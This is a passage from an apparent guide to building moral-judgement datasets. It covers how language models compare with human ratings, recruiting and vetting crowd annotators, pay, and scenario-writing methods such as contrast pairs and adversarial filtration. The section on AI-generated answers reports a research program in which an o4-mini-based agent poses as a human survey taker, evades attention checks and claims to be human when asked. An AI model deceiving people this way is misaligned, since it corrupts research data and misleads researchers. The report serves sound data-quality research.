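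Awad and colleagues also acknowledge that the visitors selected themselves. These visitors probably resembled internet users with an interest in driverless cars more than they resembled their countries' populations. Only 492,921 people, about a fifth of the total, filled in the survey on age, income, education and beliefs. The researchers were somewhat reassured that countries culturally closer to the United States on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, also answered more like it. However, the correlation was moderate (0.49), and it does little to show whether visitors from any one country were typical of it.

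Volunteers need a reason to take part, and here they did so because the task worked as a game. People who come for entertainment will answer 13 questions about runaway cars but are less likely to read 400 words about someone's dispute over a wedding invitation. The dilemmas also had to be simple, with every death certain and every character's age and status known. A question about lying to a parent or refusing overtime would not have fitted the format.

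### How well language models match people

Language models are the fastest and cheapest source of moral judgements, and early results suggested they were accurate too. Schröder and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

Schröder and colleagues took 30 of those scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, to alter the meaning while keeping the text nearly the same. People and four models rated both versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

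| Change in wording | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners became "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" became "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average between the two wordings, and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. Centaur, one of the four models, did no better than the ordinary model its developers had started from, even though they had trained it on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

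The high correlations on the original scenarios showed only that the models could tell clearly good scenarios from clearly bad ones. All 30 had average human ratings either below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a program that answered only "good" or "bad" would have correlated with those averages at 0.99. Many datasets also consist largely of such obvious cases.

The fall on the new wording should also be interpreted with caution. All four models were old or small by the standards of 2026, and stronger ones would probably distinguish "shaming" from "shaving". Some rewordings were bizarre, such as closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", and people disagreed about them more. The experiment gives good reason to test any model on freshly written items, but it doesn't measure what current models can do.

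Newer models match the majority on familiar material. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agreed with the human majority on 88% to 89% of items, but agreed less with people about the reasons. On items about duties, the reasons that models and people chose overlapped by only 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar gap using a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. Five models ranked the doctor's possible responses by moral character as people did, but rated whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

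### Whether models reproduce disagreement

A researcher who wants to record a range of views needs the spread of answers as well as the average. Russo and colleagues tested whether a model reproduces this spread. For each of their 1,618 dilemmas, they asked the model for as many judgements as there were human ones, then compared the proportions that found the act acceptable. If 50% of the human judgements and 84% of the model's were "acceptable", the gap would be 0.34.

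The best single models had an average gap of 0.25 from human judgements. Models did well where at least 90% of people agreed but badly where people split evenly, with a gap of about 0.34 for the GPT models. Chance explains some of that gap, because each dilemma had only about 32 human judgements, and two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 on average. The rest comes from the models' failure to reproduce disagreement. On the most divisive dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

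Asking a model to answer as people of various ages and genders did not help. Combining the answers of several different models helped slightly, reducing the average gap to 0.22. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values accounted for 82% of those the models mentioned and 35% of those people mentioned. Autonomy alone made up 22% of the models' mentions, compared with under 6% of people's.

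Other studies also found differences between language models' moral judgements and people's. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with two international surveys and found that the models understated how far countries differ, especially on sexual and family matters, and rated most topics as more acceptable than people did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that larger models' preferences on Moral Machine dilemmas match people's overall but are exaggerated, almost all-or-nothing. Newer versions aren't reliably closer to human preferences. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), a January 2024 version of GPT-4 was closer than most of the GPT-4o and o1 models that followed it.

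However, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), a review, cites studies in which careful prompts or further training on survey answers brought a model's spread of responses close to people's. Russo and colleagues improved the match by 64% by giving the model sets of values that people had mentioned in similar dilemmas. But these methods rely on human data, so a researcher who has none cannot know whether the model's spread is right.

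### Models as assistants and stand-ins

A compromise is to let a model suggest labels and have a person review each one. Schroeder and colleagues tested this in the theme-tagging experiment, with 410 workers and more than 7,000 annotations. Some workers saw only the excerpt. Others also saw a language model's tags, with or without a note that they came from AI, or found the tags already highlighted.

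GPT-4's tag suggestions did not save workers time. Workers took 66 to 91 seconds per New York excerpt with suggestions, compared with 54 without, though some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident. A majority of them chose 81% to 87% of the tags GPT-4 suggested, whereas a majority of those working without suggestions chose 40% of the tags it would have proposed. Telling workers that the tags came from AI made little difference.

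This had two bad effects. The theme that people had based vaccine decisions on data went from appearing 4 times to 19, enough to change an analyst's view of what had motivated the community. When the researchers scored the same model against the assisted labels, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the model had not changed. Agreement among workers also rose, which a researcher could easily mistake for better data.

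The workers were tagging themes, not making moral judgements, so the effect on moral labels could be larger or smaller. It is safer to collect people's answers before they see a model's. Workers who secretly consult a chatbot create the same problem, except that the researcher doesn't know about it.

Replacing some of the annotators outright is another option, and Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, offer a way to decide when that is justified. Their AltRA-Test needs a set of items with at least three human labels each, and the same people need not have labelled every item. It works as follows:

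1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and pick three human labels for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels.
3. Swap one of the three labels on each item for the model's label and calculate alpha again.
4. Allow the second alpha to be slightly lower than the first, by up to a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the second alpha stays within the allowance in at least about 95% of the repeats.

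If people's alpha is 0.40, for example, their disagreement is 0.60 and the allowance is 0.06, so the mixed group's alpha may fall to just above 0.34. About 100 items are often enough for the test. At the rates in the budget above, 300 human labels would cost under $70 in wages, so cost is rarely a good reason to skip it.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. They advise against using the test where human alpha is below 0.2, because a model answering at random can start to pass when alpha is below about 0.1.

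A pass means that the model's label is about as good as one more label from the same group for finding what the group shares. It doesn't mean that researchers can do without the group, and it cannot reveal a prejudice that the model and the annotators share. With moral data, a model can pass by giving the majority's answer. On Scruples, human alpha was 0.38, and swapping in labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45. This increase is useful to researchers who want one answer per item, but it is a problem for those who want to record how people split, because it suggests that the model's labels obscure some of the disagreement.

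Omar and colleagues therefore propose two stricter versions. The first also fails a model that raises agreement too much. The second runs the test separately within each demographic group, which requires at least three labels per item from every group. They tried the second version on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. Four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but three of them failed when the test used only Latino annotators' labels.

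### Which source suits which purpose

| Purpose | Best source | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how a specified population divides on everyday acts | Paid crowd, recruited to match that population | Missing groups; scenarios too short to judge |
| Find realistic conflicts with full context | Online community | Unknown commenters; have people from the target population label the stories again |
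| Compare many countries on a few simple factors | Volunteers | Self-selection; a format that has to entertain |
| Identify the moral values a text expresses | Trained annotators, at least two per language | Shared education; agreement reached through discussion |
| Collect detailed reasons from several moral traditions | Paid scholars and other thinkers | Leaders who differ from ordinary members |
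| Try out question wording before paying people | Language model | Clear cases that any model gets right |
| Add labels where one shared answer per item is enough | Language model that passes the AltRA-Test on the same task | Prejudices that the model shares with the annotators |
| Record minority views or the split of opinion | Paid crowd with many annotators per item | Model suggestions that pull people towards one answer |

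## Recruiting workers and finding out who they are

Researchers can no longer hire paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for ETHICS. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that the platform closed permanently on 30 September 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reported that Amazon had stopped accepting new customers in July and then gave the remaining ones 35 days' notice.

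The closure also makes the early datasets harder to check, because nobody can have the same pool of workers label the items again. Amazon will keep customers' transaction histories online only until 28 January 2027, so anyone who wants to document what an old project paid will need to download the records before then.

### Where researchers recruit now

Prolific is the most likely replacement. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 53 had used Prolific and 47 had used Mechanical Turk. Companies such as Scale AI and Mercor also recruit people to train AI models, but newer firms of this kind mainly sell selected workforces and expert annotation.

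*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prolific had 101,954 active workers in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada in July 2026. Most of Prolific's listed workers live in OECD countries, which are mainly rich democracies. A researcher who wants moral views from Africa or South Asia will probably need a local recruiter.

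The American workers differ from other Americans in ways that matter for moral data. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, gave the same survey to 1,510 Americans through Prolific's "representative sample" option and to 1,099 from Ipsos and other polling panels. The panels had matched their sample to the census on six traits.

| Trait | Prolific sample | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
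| Aged 55 or over | 36.5% | 38% (census) |
| White | 64% | 58% (census) |
| Black | 14% | 12% (census) |
| Hispanic | 8% | 19% (census) |
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% (Ipsos) |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% (Ipsos) |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 6% | 39% (census) |
| Atheist, agnostic or no religion | 36% | 22% (Ipsos) |
| Politics, from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative) | 2.83 | 3.14 (Ipsos) |

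The respondents are close to the national figure in age but much more educated. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which used Prolific, also had respondents who were more educated and more liberal than the public. The income gap is suspiciously large for such an educated group, but some people may have reported their own income, whereas the census figure appears to be for households.

### How the pool narrows

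How people hear about a platform affects who joins it. In July 2021 a TikTok video about Prolific went viral, and participants in its studies were soon disproportionately young women. Prolific explained in *We recently went viral on TikTok* that it had mostly left demographic balance to researchers. A researcher who collected half of a moral dataset in June and the other half in August could have mistaken a change in who was taking part for a change in opinion.

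Researchers then usually restrict a task by country and by approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that earlier customers accepted. On Prolific this rate is weak evidence of care, since Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions. Requiring a minimum number of approved submissions also excludes newcomers. Even when Sehgal and colleagues recruited 2,500 people without this requirement, workers with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented in all three countries studied.

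The time of day when a survey opens also affects who answers it. The same survey was open to all three countries, and 71% of respondents were British, although the United Kingdom supplies about 32% of the combined pool. This was partly because the survey went live during the British morning, when most Americans were asleep. Releasing places in small batches over several days and evenings would reduce the problem.

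A qualification test can narrow the pool much further. People who wanted to work on Social Chemistry 101 first took a paid test, with a quiz on each writing guideline and a manual review of sample rules. Those who passed worked on a few situations in a staging pool, where the researchers reviewed every rule, before joining the main group. The researchers then spot-checked the main group's work in every batch.

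Forbes and colleagues ended up with 137 workers, of whom 89% were white and 7%, or about ten people, were Black. Forty-four percent had a bachelor's degree, and another 36% had some college or an associate's degree. Workers mostly described themselves as middle class (47%) or working class (41%). At least 85% were under 50, and 63% had no children, so only about 50 workers could draw on experience as parents for a dataset full of family disputes. The group was more balanced by sex (55% women) and location (about a quarter lived in rural areas).

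The vetting probably made the rules clearer, and paying for the test meant that applicants did not risk working for nothing. But a quiz favours people who are used to quizzes, and a reviewer could mistake an unfamiliar moral view for a failure to follow the guidelines. Readers cannot tell whether either affected who passed, because Forbes and colleagues describe the workers who passed but not the applicants. Asking applicants a few demographic questions would let a researcher check whether the test changed the demographic mix of the workers.

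A few workers often do most of the work. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the Prolific records of 408 experienced workers, who had made 712,930 submissions, an average of about 1,750 each. The Gini coefficient for these submissions was 0.575, where 0 means everyone did the same amount and 1 means one person did everything.

A group's share of the annotators can differ from its share of the labels. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators are Black, but ten white annotators supply 60% of the labels and the other 90 people share the rest equally. Black annotators then supply 20/90 of the remaining 40%, or about 9% of the labels. Researchers should therefore report each group's share of the labels as well as its share of the annotators, and cap how many items one person can label.

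### What quotas and panels can correct

A quota is a target number for each group. A researcher might accept the first 60 men and the first 60 women who arrive, closing the task to each group once it is full. This controls the number of men and women but not the sample's other traits. Separate quotas for age and race can still produce a sample in which nearly all the Black annotators are under 30, so it is better to set targets for combinations of traits.

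Stratified sampling divides the available people into such combinations, called strata, and draws at random from each. Five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 strata, so 100 annotators would average two per stratum. Prolific stratifies its representative samples by age, sex and either ethnicity or political affiliation, and warns that one participant may represent an entire subgroup. It doesn't yet match samples on education or socio-economic status, which helps explain the table above.

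Neither method can correct for differences between people who join a platform and otherwise similar people who don't. After the Sentience Institute adjusted both of its samples to the census, the two still differed on 82% of the questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample and 66% of the other sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Differences in demographics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI. The survey was about AI, which Prolific workers know unusually well, so the gap may be smaller on lying or family duties. But in 2016 Pew Research Center studied ten online samples on other subjects and found that how well a sample matched the public's demographics was a poor guide to how accurate its answers were.

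Quotas can also bring in people who answer less carefully. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* compared 13,053 people who took the same survey in 2022 and 2023. The samples matched most strictly on demographics were closest to the public in both demographics and attitudes, but their members were less attentive. This may be partly because about 70% of them answered on phones, compared with under 10% in the other samples. Researchers who recruit this way should check that long scenarios are readable on a small screen.

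The organiser of a probability panel draws addresses or phone numbers at random and invites the people selected. Nobody can volunteer, and nearly every adult has a known chance of being invited. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared estimates from these panels and from samples of volunteers with benchmarks such as government surveys. Pew runs a probability panel itself, but Langer Research (2026) also lists nine studies in which samples of volunteers gave less accurate estimates of political and social attitudes and behaviour.

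Panel organisers work hard to keep groups that are reluctant to take part. For a survey in January 2026, for example, Pew Research Center (2026) let people answer online or by telephone and paid them between $5 and $20, depending on how hard their group is to reach. Many invited people still decline, and those who accept may be unusually public-spirited. A panel may also include only a handful of people from a small religion, and its members are unlikely to label thousands of items. For most moral datasets, it makes sense to have a panel answer a few dozen items and crowd workers label the rest.

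### Asking annotators about themselves

Researchers can compare annotators with a target population only on questions that population has also been asked, so they should copy the wording of a national survey where they can. The traits Pew Research Center (2026) uses to adjust its panel are a good starting list. They include age, gender, race and ethnicity, education, region, religion, party and frequency of internet use, as well as birthplace and years in the country for groups with many immigrants. For a moral dataset, researchers should also ask about traits relevant to its scenarios, such as whether annotators have children or care for a relative.

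It is usually best to ask demographic questions after the labelling, because someone who has just ticked "Catholic" may judge an item about contraception as they think a Catholic should. But people who quit halfway never reach the questions, so researchers can't tell who dropped out. Platforms such as Prolific already have workers' answers to many demographic questions, which solves most of this problem and lets researchers fill quotas without asking anything first.

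Class needs several questions because its usual measures often disagree. A doctoral student with lawyers for parents may earn $25,000, and a plumber without a degree may earn $90,000. Income puts the plumber higher, education puts the student higher, and either might choose "middle class". Researchers should ask for:

- household income before tax, and how many people live on it;
- the annotator's highest qualification, and their parents';
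- current or most recent occupation, including whether they supervise others;
- the class they would say they belong to, with the same options as a national survey.

Forbes and colleagues recorded self-described class, income and education as separate variables, which is better than treating a degree as a substitute for all three.

These answers can identify people, and the dataset links them to opinions on subjects such as abortion and infidelity. A pool like Social Chemistry's has about ten Black workers, and among all workers a quarter are rural and 19% are in their forties. If these traits are independent, the expected number of Black rural workers in their forties is 10 × 0.25 × 0.19, or about 0.5, so a published row with those three details would probably point to one person. Researchers should replace platform IDs with random ones, publish answers in broad bands, merge very small groups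 and offer "prefer not to say" on every question. They can share the detailed file only with other researchers who agree not to identify anyone. They should explain the risk and these protections to annotators before the work starts.

### False identities and AI-generated answers

Some workers are not who they claim to be. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, researchers attribute most bad data to people, including workers abroad who use traded accounts. Even if someone abroad labels every item carefully, using an American's account can cause the dataset to record their views as American.

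The risk of false claims is greatest for small groups, which are often the ones researchers most want to add. Suppose 2% of workers belong to a certain religion, and 2% of the others will claim to belong if a task requires it. Among 1,000 workers, 20 will be members and about 20 more will falsely claim to be, so about half the recruits will not belong to the religion. To avoid this, researchers can select people by answers they gave the platform earlier, without announcing which answer qualifies, and then ask again to check that the answers match.

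AI programs can now also pose as human survey takers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to take online surveys by itself. It starts with an invented person's age, race, education, income and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17. It also adjusted its answers to fit its invented education, naming 95.5% of state capitals when posing as a postgraduate and 30% when posing as someone who had not finished high school.

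Westwood drew the programs' invented traits from census figures, so a pool of only these programs would match the nation's demographics almost perfectly. A close demographic match is therefore no evidence that the annotators are real people.

The experiment showed what such a program can do when someone gives it a survey, but it did not measure how many such programs are in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that a program would also have to pass a platform's identity checks and build a believable account history. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

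Estimates of how common these programs are differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms in 2026. It found automated answers in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Most of the automated answers looked like the work of older scripted bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detection test caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Prolific funded the study, built the test and has not let outsiders examine it. Platforms commonly fund such studies, and OConnel et al. (2025) describe earlier ones in which Prolific and a rival each paid for comparisons that favoured them.

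*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests catch every AI agent and people fail as rarely online as in person, AI agents would make up about 4% of respondents on the lowest platform and 40% on the highest. People at home are probably more distracted, so these estimates may be too high. Both studies found large differences between platforms, so the choice of platform matters more than any average.

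Real workers who consult a chatbot are a separate problem, and the evidence on them is better. Sehgal and colleagues compared 408 workers' Prolific records with their donated ChatGPT histories. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of submissions, and the rate had not risen in over three years. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Most of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect, so the true rate could be higher.

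Moral data face risks that the average doesn't show. About half the assisted submissions involved fixed options or ratings, the usual format for moral labels, but Prolific's AI detector covers only written answers. Just over half of the assisted submissions involved attitudes, preferences or other personal judgements. Researchers also approved all 60 assisted submissions to studies that had clearly banned AI.

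A chatbot saves writers more effort than it saves annotators, so writers are more likely to use one. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a crowd task in which up to 24% of workers used a language model despite being asked not to. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers and found that 44 of the 100 with experience of written tasks had noticed AI-generated answers. These 44 relied mostly on writing style and unusual speed, and 17 of them had rejected submissions for such reasons. Neither sign proves that a worker used AI, and a worker whose submission is wrongly rejected loses both pay and reputation.

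### Checking care without removing dissent

Any check that compares a worker's moral answers with the majority's will remove some careful people who disagree, as the screening for Scruples may have done. It is safer to use questions whose answers don't depend on the worker's values. For example, after the item about the teenage daughter, a researcher can ask whose messages the parent read, which workers can answer whether or not they approve of the parent reading them.

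Repeating items also helps detect careless workers when the items have no correct answer. A person who clicks yes or no at random will match their own earlier answer half the time, and will match on all four of four repeated items only one time in 16. Careful people sometimes change their minds, so one or two mismatches should lead to a closer look, not automatic removal.

A hard reading question may mostly remove people who have less schooling or whose first language differs from the survey's, so more checks are not always better. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* found that two attention checks early in a survey improved the answers without making the samples less representative. Westwood's program would pass most simple checks, but video is harder to fake for now. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents and 17%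 of AI programs passed a video check. Researchers should record the demographics of everyone they remove. If 5% of graduates and 20% of people without a degree fail, the checks are adding to the skew that the quotas were meant to fix.

### Pay and who stays

Paying workers per item rewards them for rushing. At 25 cents an item, a worker who spends a minute on each earns $15 an hour, and one who spends 20 seconds earns $45. A low rate makes this worse, because people who need the money have to rush to earn a reasonable wage, and those with better options leave.

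Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk from 2008 and helped organise its workers, said in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that customers often paid far below the minimum wage and could refuse to pay for finished work without consequences. Amazon periodically suspended workers without explanation, and Pawloski's group helped more than 1,000 of them correct mistaken suspensions. In a 2016 survey that Pawloski cites, over half of the workers earned less than the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour. Prolific's 2024 page *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes* lists a minimum rate of $8 or £6 an hour, only slightly above the federal minimum.

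Insecure pay may affect the labels as well as the workers. Someone who can lose an hour's wages over one rejection has a reason to give the moral answer the customer seems to want. Researchers can remove that reason by promising in advance that no one will lose pay for a moral opinion. They should also base the rate on how long slower workers took in a trial, pay for time spent on instructions and tests, and let people skip distressing items without penalty. Offering more money to hard-to-recruit groups, as Pew does, is often a better way to fill a quota than waiting for them.

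Higher pay will not solve every problem. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI assistance was somewhat more common on better-paid tasks, even after controlling for task length. But cheap recruitment can end up costing more. In the ten-platform comparison, platforms that recruit and manage their own workers charged more per response than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels, but they cost less per usable response.

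## Getting workers to write scenarios

A varied group of writers will still produce a narrow dataset if the writing task doesn't let them draw on what they know. ETHICS is a useful case because Hendrycks and colleagues published the forms their workers filled in.

### The ETHICS writing task

Applicants first took a qualification test. For the part on well-being, they had to find the flaws in sample answers. One sample began "I work at a coffee shop" and ranked being laid off as more pleasant than simply working there. Workers who passed could look at good and bad examples in a tab beside the form while they wrote.

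The form for everyday morality required the clearly wrong scenario and its counterpart to share an action or a setting and use similar words. The instructions ruled out obvious words such as "killed" and "cocaine" and encouraged writers to be "tricky and clever". The form rejected very short answers and had a "Get Inspiration" button.

A careful project would also remove near-copies when other workers review the scenarios. However, Hendrycks and colleagues answered "Unknown" when a standard documentation form asked about redundant items.

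Workers filled in similar forms for the other parts of ETHICS.

| Part | What a worker wrote | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Two similar scenarios that show different character traits | Seeing a man run for the elevator, Eric holds the door with his foot, or presses the button to close it |
| Duty | A request, with good and bad excuses for refusing it | Asked to walk a dog: it had a walk 30 minutes ago, or the neighbours don't walk theirs |
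| Well-being | Two similar scenarios, one more pleasant than the other | On a first date, the narrator's mother insists on texts, or insists on coming along |
| Justice | Two reasonable and two unreasonable claims to deserve something, in similar words | |

Besides avoiding divisive topics, Hendrycks and colleagues removed highly political or sexual stories from the longer scenarios, which they took from Reddit. They narrowed the material further with a form that asked writers to imagine whether their relatives would agree with the verdict if they read each scenario. Writers from devout and secular families would probably leave out different things. The researchers did not save the raw submissions, so nobody can find out which scenarios the reviewers rejected.

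### Pairs that differ by a few words

Pairs make it harder for a model to get the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose most scenarios that mention a wallet have the label "wrong". A model could learn to associate wallets with wrongdoing and ignore what the narrator did. If each of these scenarios is paired with a near-identical one in which the narrator hands the wallet in, the word "wallet" no longer predicts the label.

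Researchers call such groups of items contrast sets. For several tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues required a small Damerau–Levenshtein distance between paired scenarios. This distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring characters needed to turn one text into the other. The distance from "shame" to "shave" is 1.

Contrast pairs can still reveal models' mistakes. Schröder and colleagues used a scenario about a person who always pays off debts before buying "things for themselves". When they changed this phrase to "food for their children", people's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

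Writing scenarios in pairs doesn't remove every cue, because the words that differ between the two versions can also follow a pattern. In one ETHICS pair, a customer who receives too much change either "knowingly left" or "instantly returned it". If many writers put "knowingly" in the bad version, a model can learn to label scenarios by that word.

### Adversarial filtration and the hard test set

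To find scenarios that such cues would not solve, Hendrycks and colleagues used a method called adversarial filtration:

1. Split the scenarios at random, with 80% in one part and 20% in the other.
2. Train two small language models on the larger part and measure how badly each one does on every scenario in the smaller part.
3. Repeat this five times with different splits, and average the two models' errors on each scenario.
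4. Put the scenarios with the highest average error in a hard test set.

They drew the normal test set from the remaining scenarios, after another check for agreement. On everyday morality, where guessing scores 50%, the results in 2020 were:

| Model | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on ETHICS | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| BERT-base, trained on ETHICS | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| Word-averaging model, trained on ETHICS | 62.9% | 44.0% |
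| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 73.3% | 66.0% |

Wording cues probably explain part of RoBERTa-large's 27-point drop between the normal and hard tests. The word-averaging model ignores word order, so it captures little of what happens in a scenario, yet it scored 13 points above chance on the normal test. It scored below chance on the hard test, where the usual cues tend to point to the wrong answer. GPT-3 lost only 7 points, and it was given only a few examples, which left little opportunity to learn the dataset's wording patterns.

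But the size of the fall exaggerates the problem. The filter selected scenarios that close relatives of BERT and RoBERTa got wrong, so those two models were bound to do badly. It would also have selected mislabelled scenarios, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe the extra agreement check only for the normal test set. The scores are also a poor guide to newer models. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) reported in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* that GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors.

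### Rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101

Writers for Social Chemistry 101 responded to existing situations instead of inventing their own. About 62,000 of these situations were titles of Reddit posts. For each situation, Forbes and colleagues asked the writers for one to five rules of thumb that explained the basics of good behaviour as if to a five-year-old.

A rule had to contain an action and a judgement, make sense without the situation, and be neither too specific nor too vague. One training example concerned someone who had not tipped a cashier last Tuesday. "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague, and a rule that mentioned last Tuesday was too specific. The guidelines listed "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" as a good rule. Rules for the same situation had to express distinct ideas, but different workers could write the same rule for different situations,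 and about 32,000 of the 292,000 rules are word-for-word repeats.

Each method leaves out information that the other collects. For the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list four rules, including that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge. The rules show what people would consider, but nobody judges whether this punch was wrong. An ETHICS item would give a verdict on the punch without reasons, and reviewers might well have disagreed about the item and removed it.

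Social Chemistry's situations are also messier than those most people would invent, because many of them really happened. ETHICS writers often started from a concept such as desert or virtue and made up an event to illustrate it. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) questions whether moral theories are the right basis for testing AI systems, since it is unclear how much such theories shape what people do.

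### Stock situations and giveaway words

People who have to invent something quickly often choose the same few things. For one language dataset, workers read a photo caption and wrote a sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the false sentence, many wrote that someone was asleep. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, examined a third of the training data and found 1,747 uses of the word "sleeping", 84% of them in false sentences. Workers writing moral scenarios might similarly overuse stolen wallets and copied homework.

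Researchers can look for near-copies by using an embedding model to turn each scenario into a list of numbers, then calculating the cosine similarity of every pair. The similarity is 1 when the model represents two scenarios as equivalent and near 0 when it represents them as unrelated. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) applied this method to 160 model-written scenarios about workplaces and other settings. Similarity averaged 0.66 for pairs from the same sector and 0.39 for pairs from different sectors.

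Average similarity can hide many copies, so it is better to sort the pairs of scenarios by similarity and read the closest few hundred. A fixed cut-off can't replace this reading, because texts that express different ideas can also score high. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt had similarity scores above 0.8.

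Giveaway words are easier to find. For each word *w* and label *l*, calculate

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

If 45 of the 50 scenarios containing "secretly" have the label "wrong", the word scores 0.9 for that label. Proebsting and Poliak treated a score of 0.8 or higher as a giveaway and listed the most frequent words first, because a word that appears only three times has little effect. A second check is to train a simple model on individual words, or on only part of each item. A model that saw the workers' sentences without the photo captions was right 72% of the time, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance.

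When a word such as "secretly" gives away a scenario's moral label, it is usually better to ask workers for more scenarios in which the word appears with the other label, such as secretly planning a friend's birthday party. Deleting every such word would be a mistake, because doing something secretly often does make it worse, and a dataset that never mentioned lying in plain words would represent morality poorly.

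### Prolific writers

When a few people write most of a dataset, a model can learn their habits instead of the task. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this on three datasets of questions and sentences, none of them about morality. In one of these, a set of science questions called OpenBookQA, one of the 84 writers wrote 24% of the questions. Giving a model each question writer's identity raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. Models could also identify the most productive writers from the text alone.

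Geva and colleagues then tested models on writers whose work was absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell in about half the cases. Some writers may write harder questions, so the researchers moved 10% to 30% of one writer's questions into the training data. On two of the datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. Training on some of a writer's questions therefore helped with the rest, and difficulty alone could not explain the gap.

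This is a bigger problem for moral data, because the writer's own judgement often becomes the label. Social Chemistry's 137 workers averaged at least 2,100 rules each. Forbes and colleagues put each situation entirely in either the training or the test data, but the same writer's rules could appear in both, so a model could score well by learning what particular writers tend to condemn. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report how many people wrote for ETHICS, so readers cannot judge the risk.

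Researchers can test how well a model handles scenarios from new writers by splitting the data by writer. They record an anonymous writer ID with each scenario and reserve all the scenarios from about a fifth of the writers for the test set. They can then compare the model's score on this split with its score on a random split. They should do this during collection, while they can still recruit more writers and limit how much each one contributes if the gap is large.

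### Narrow instructions and narrow experience

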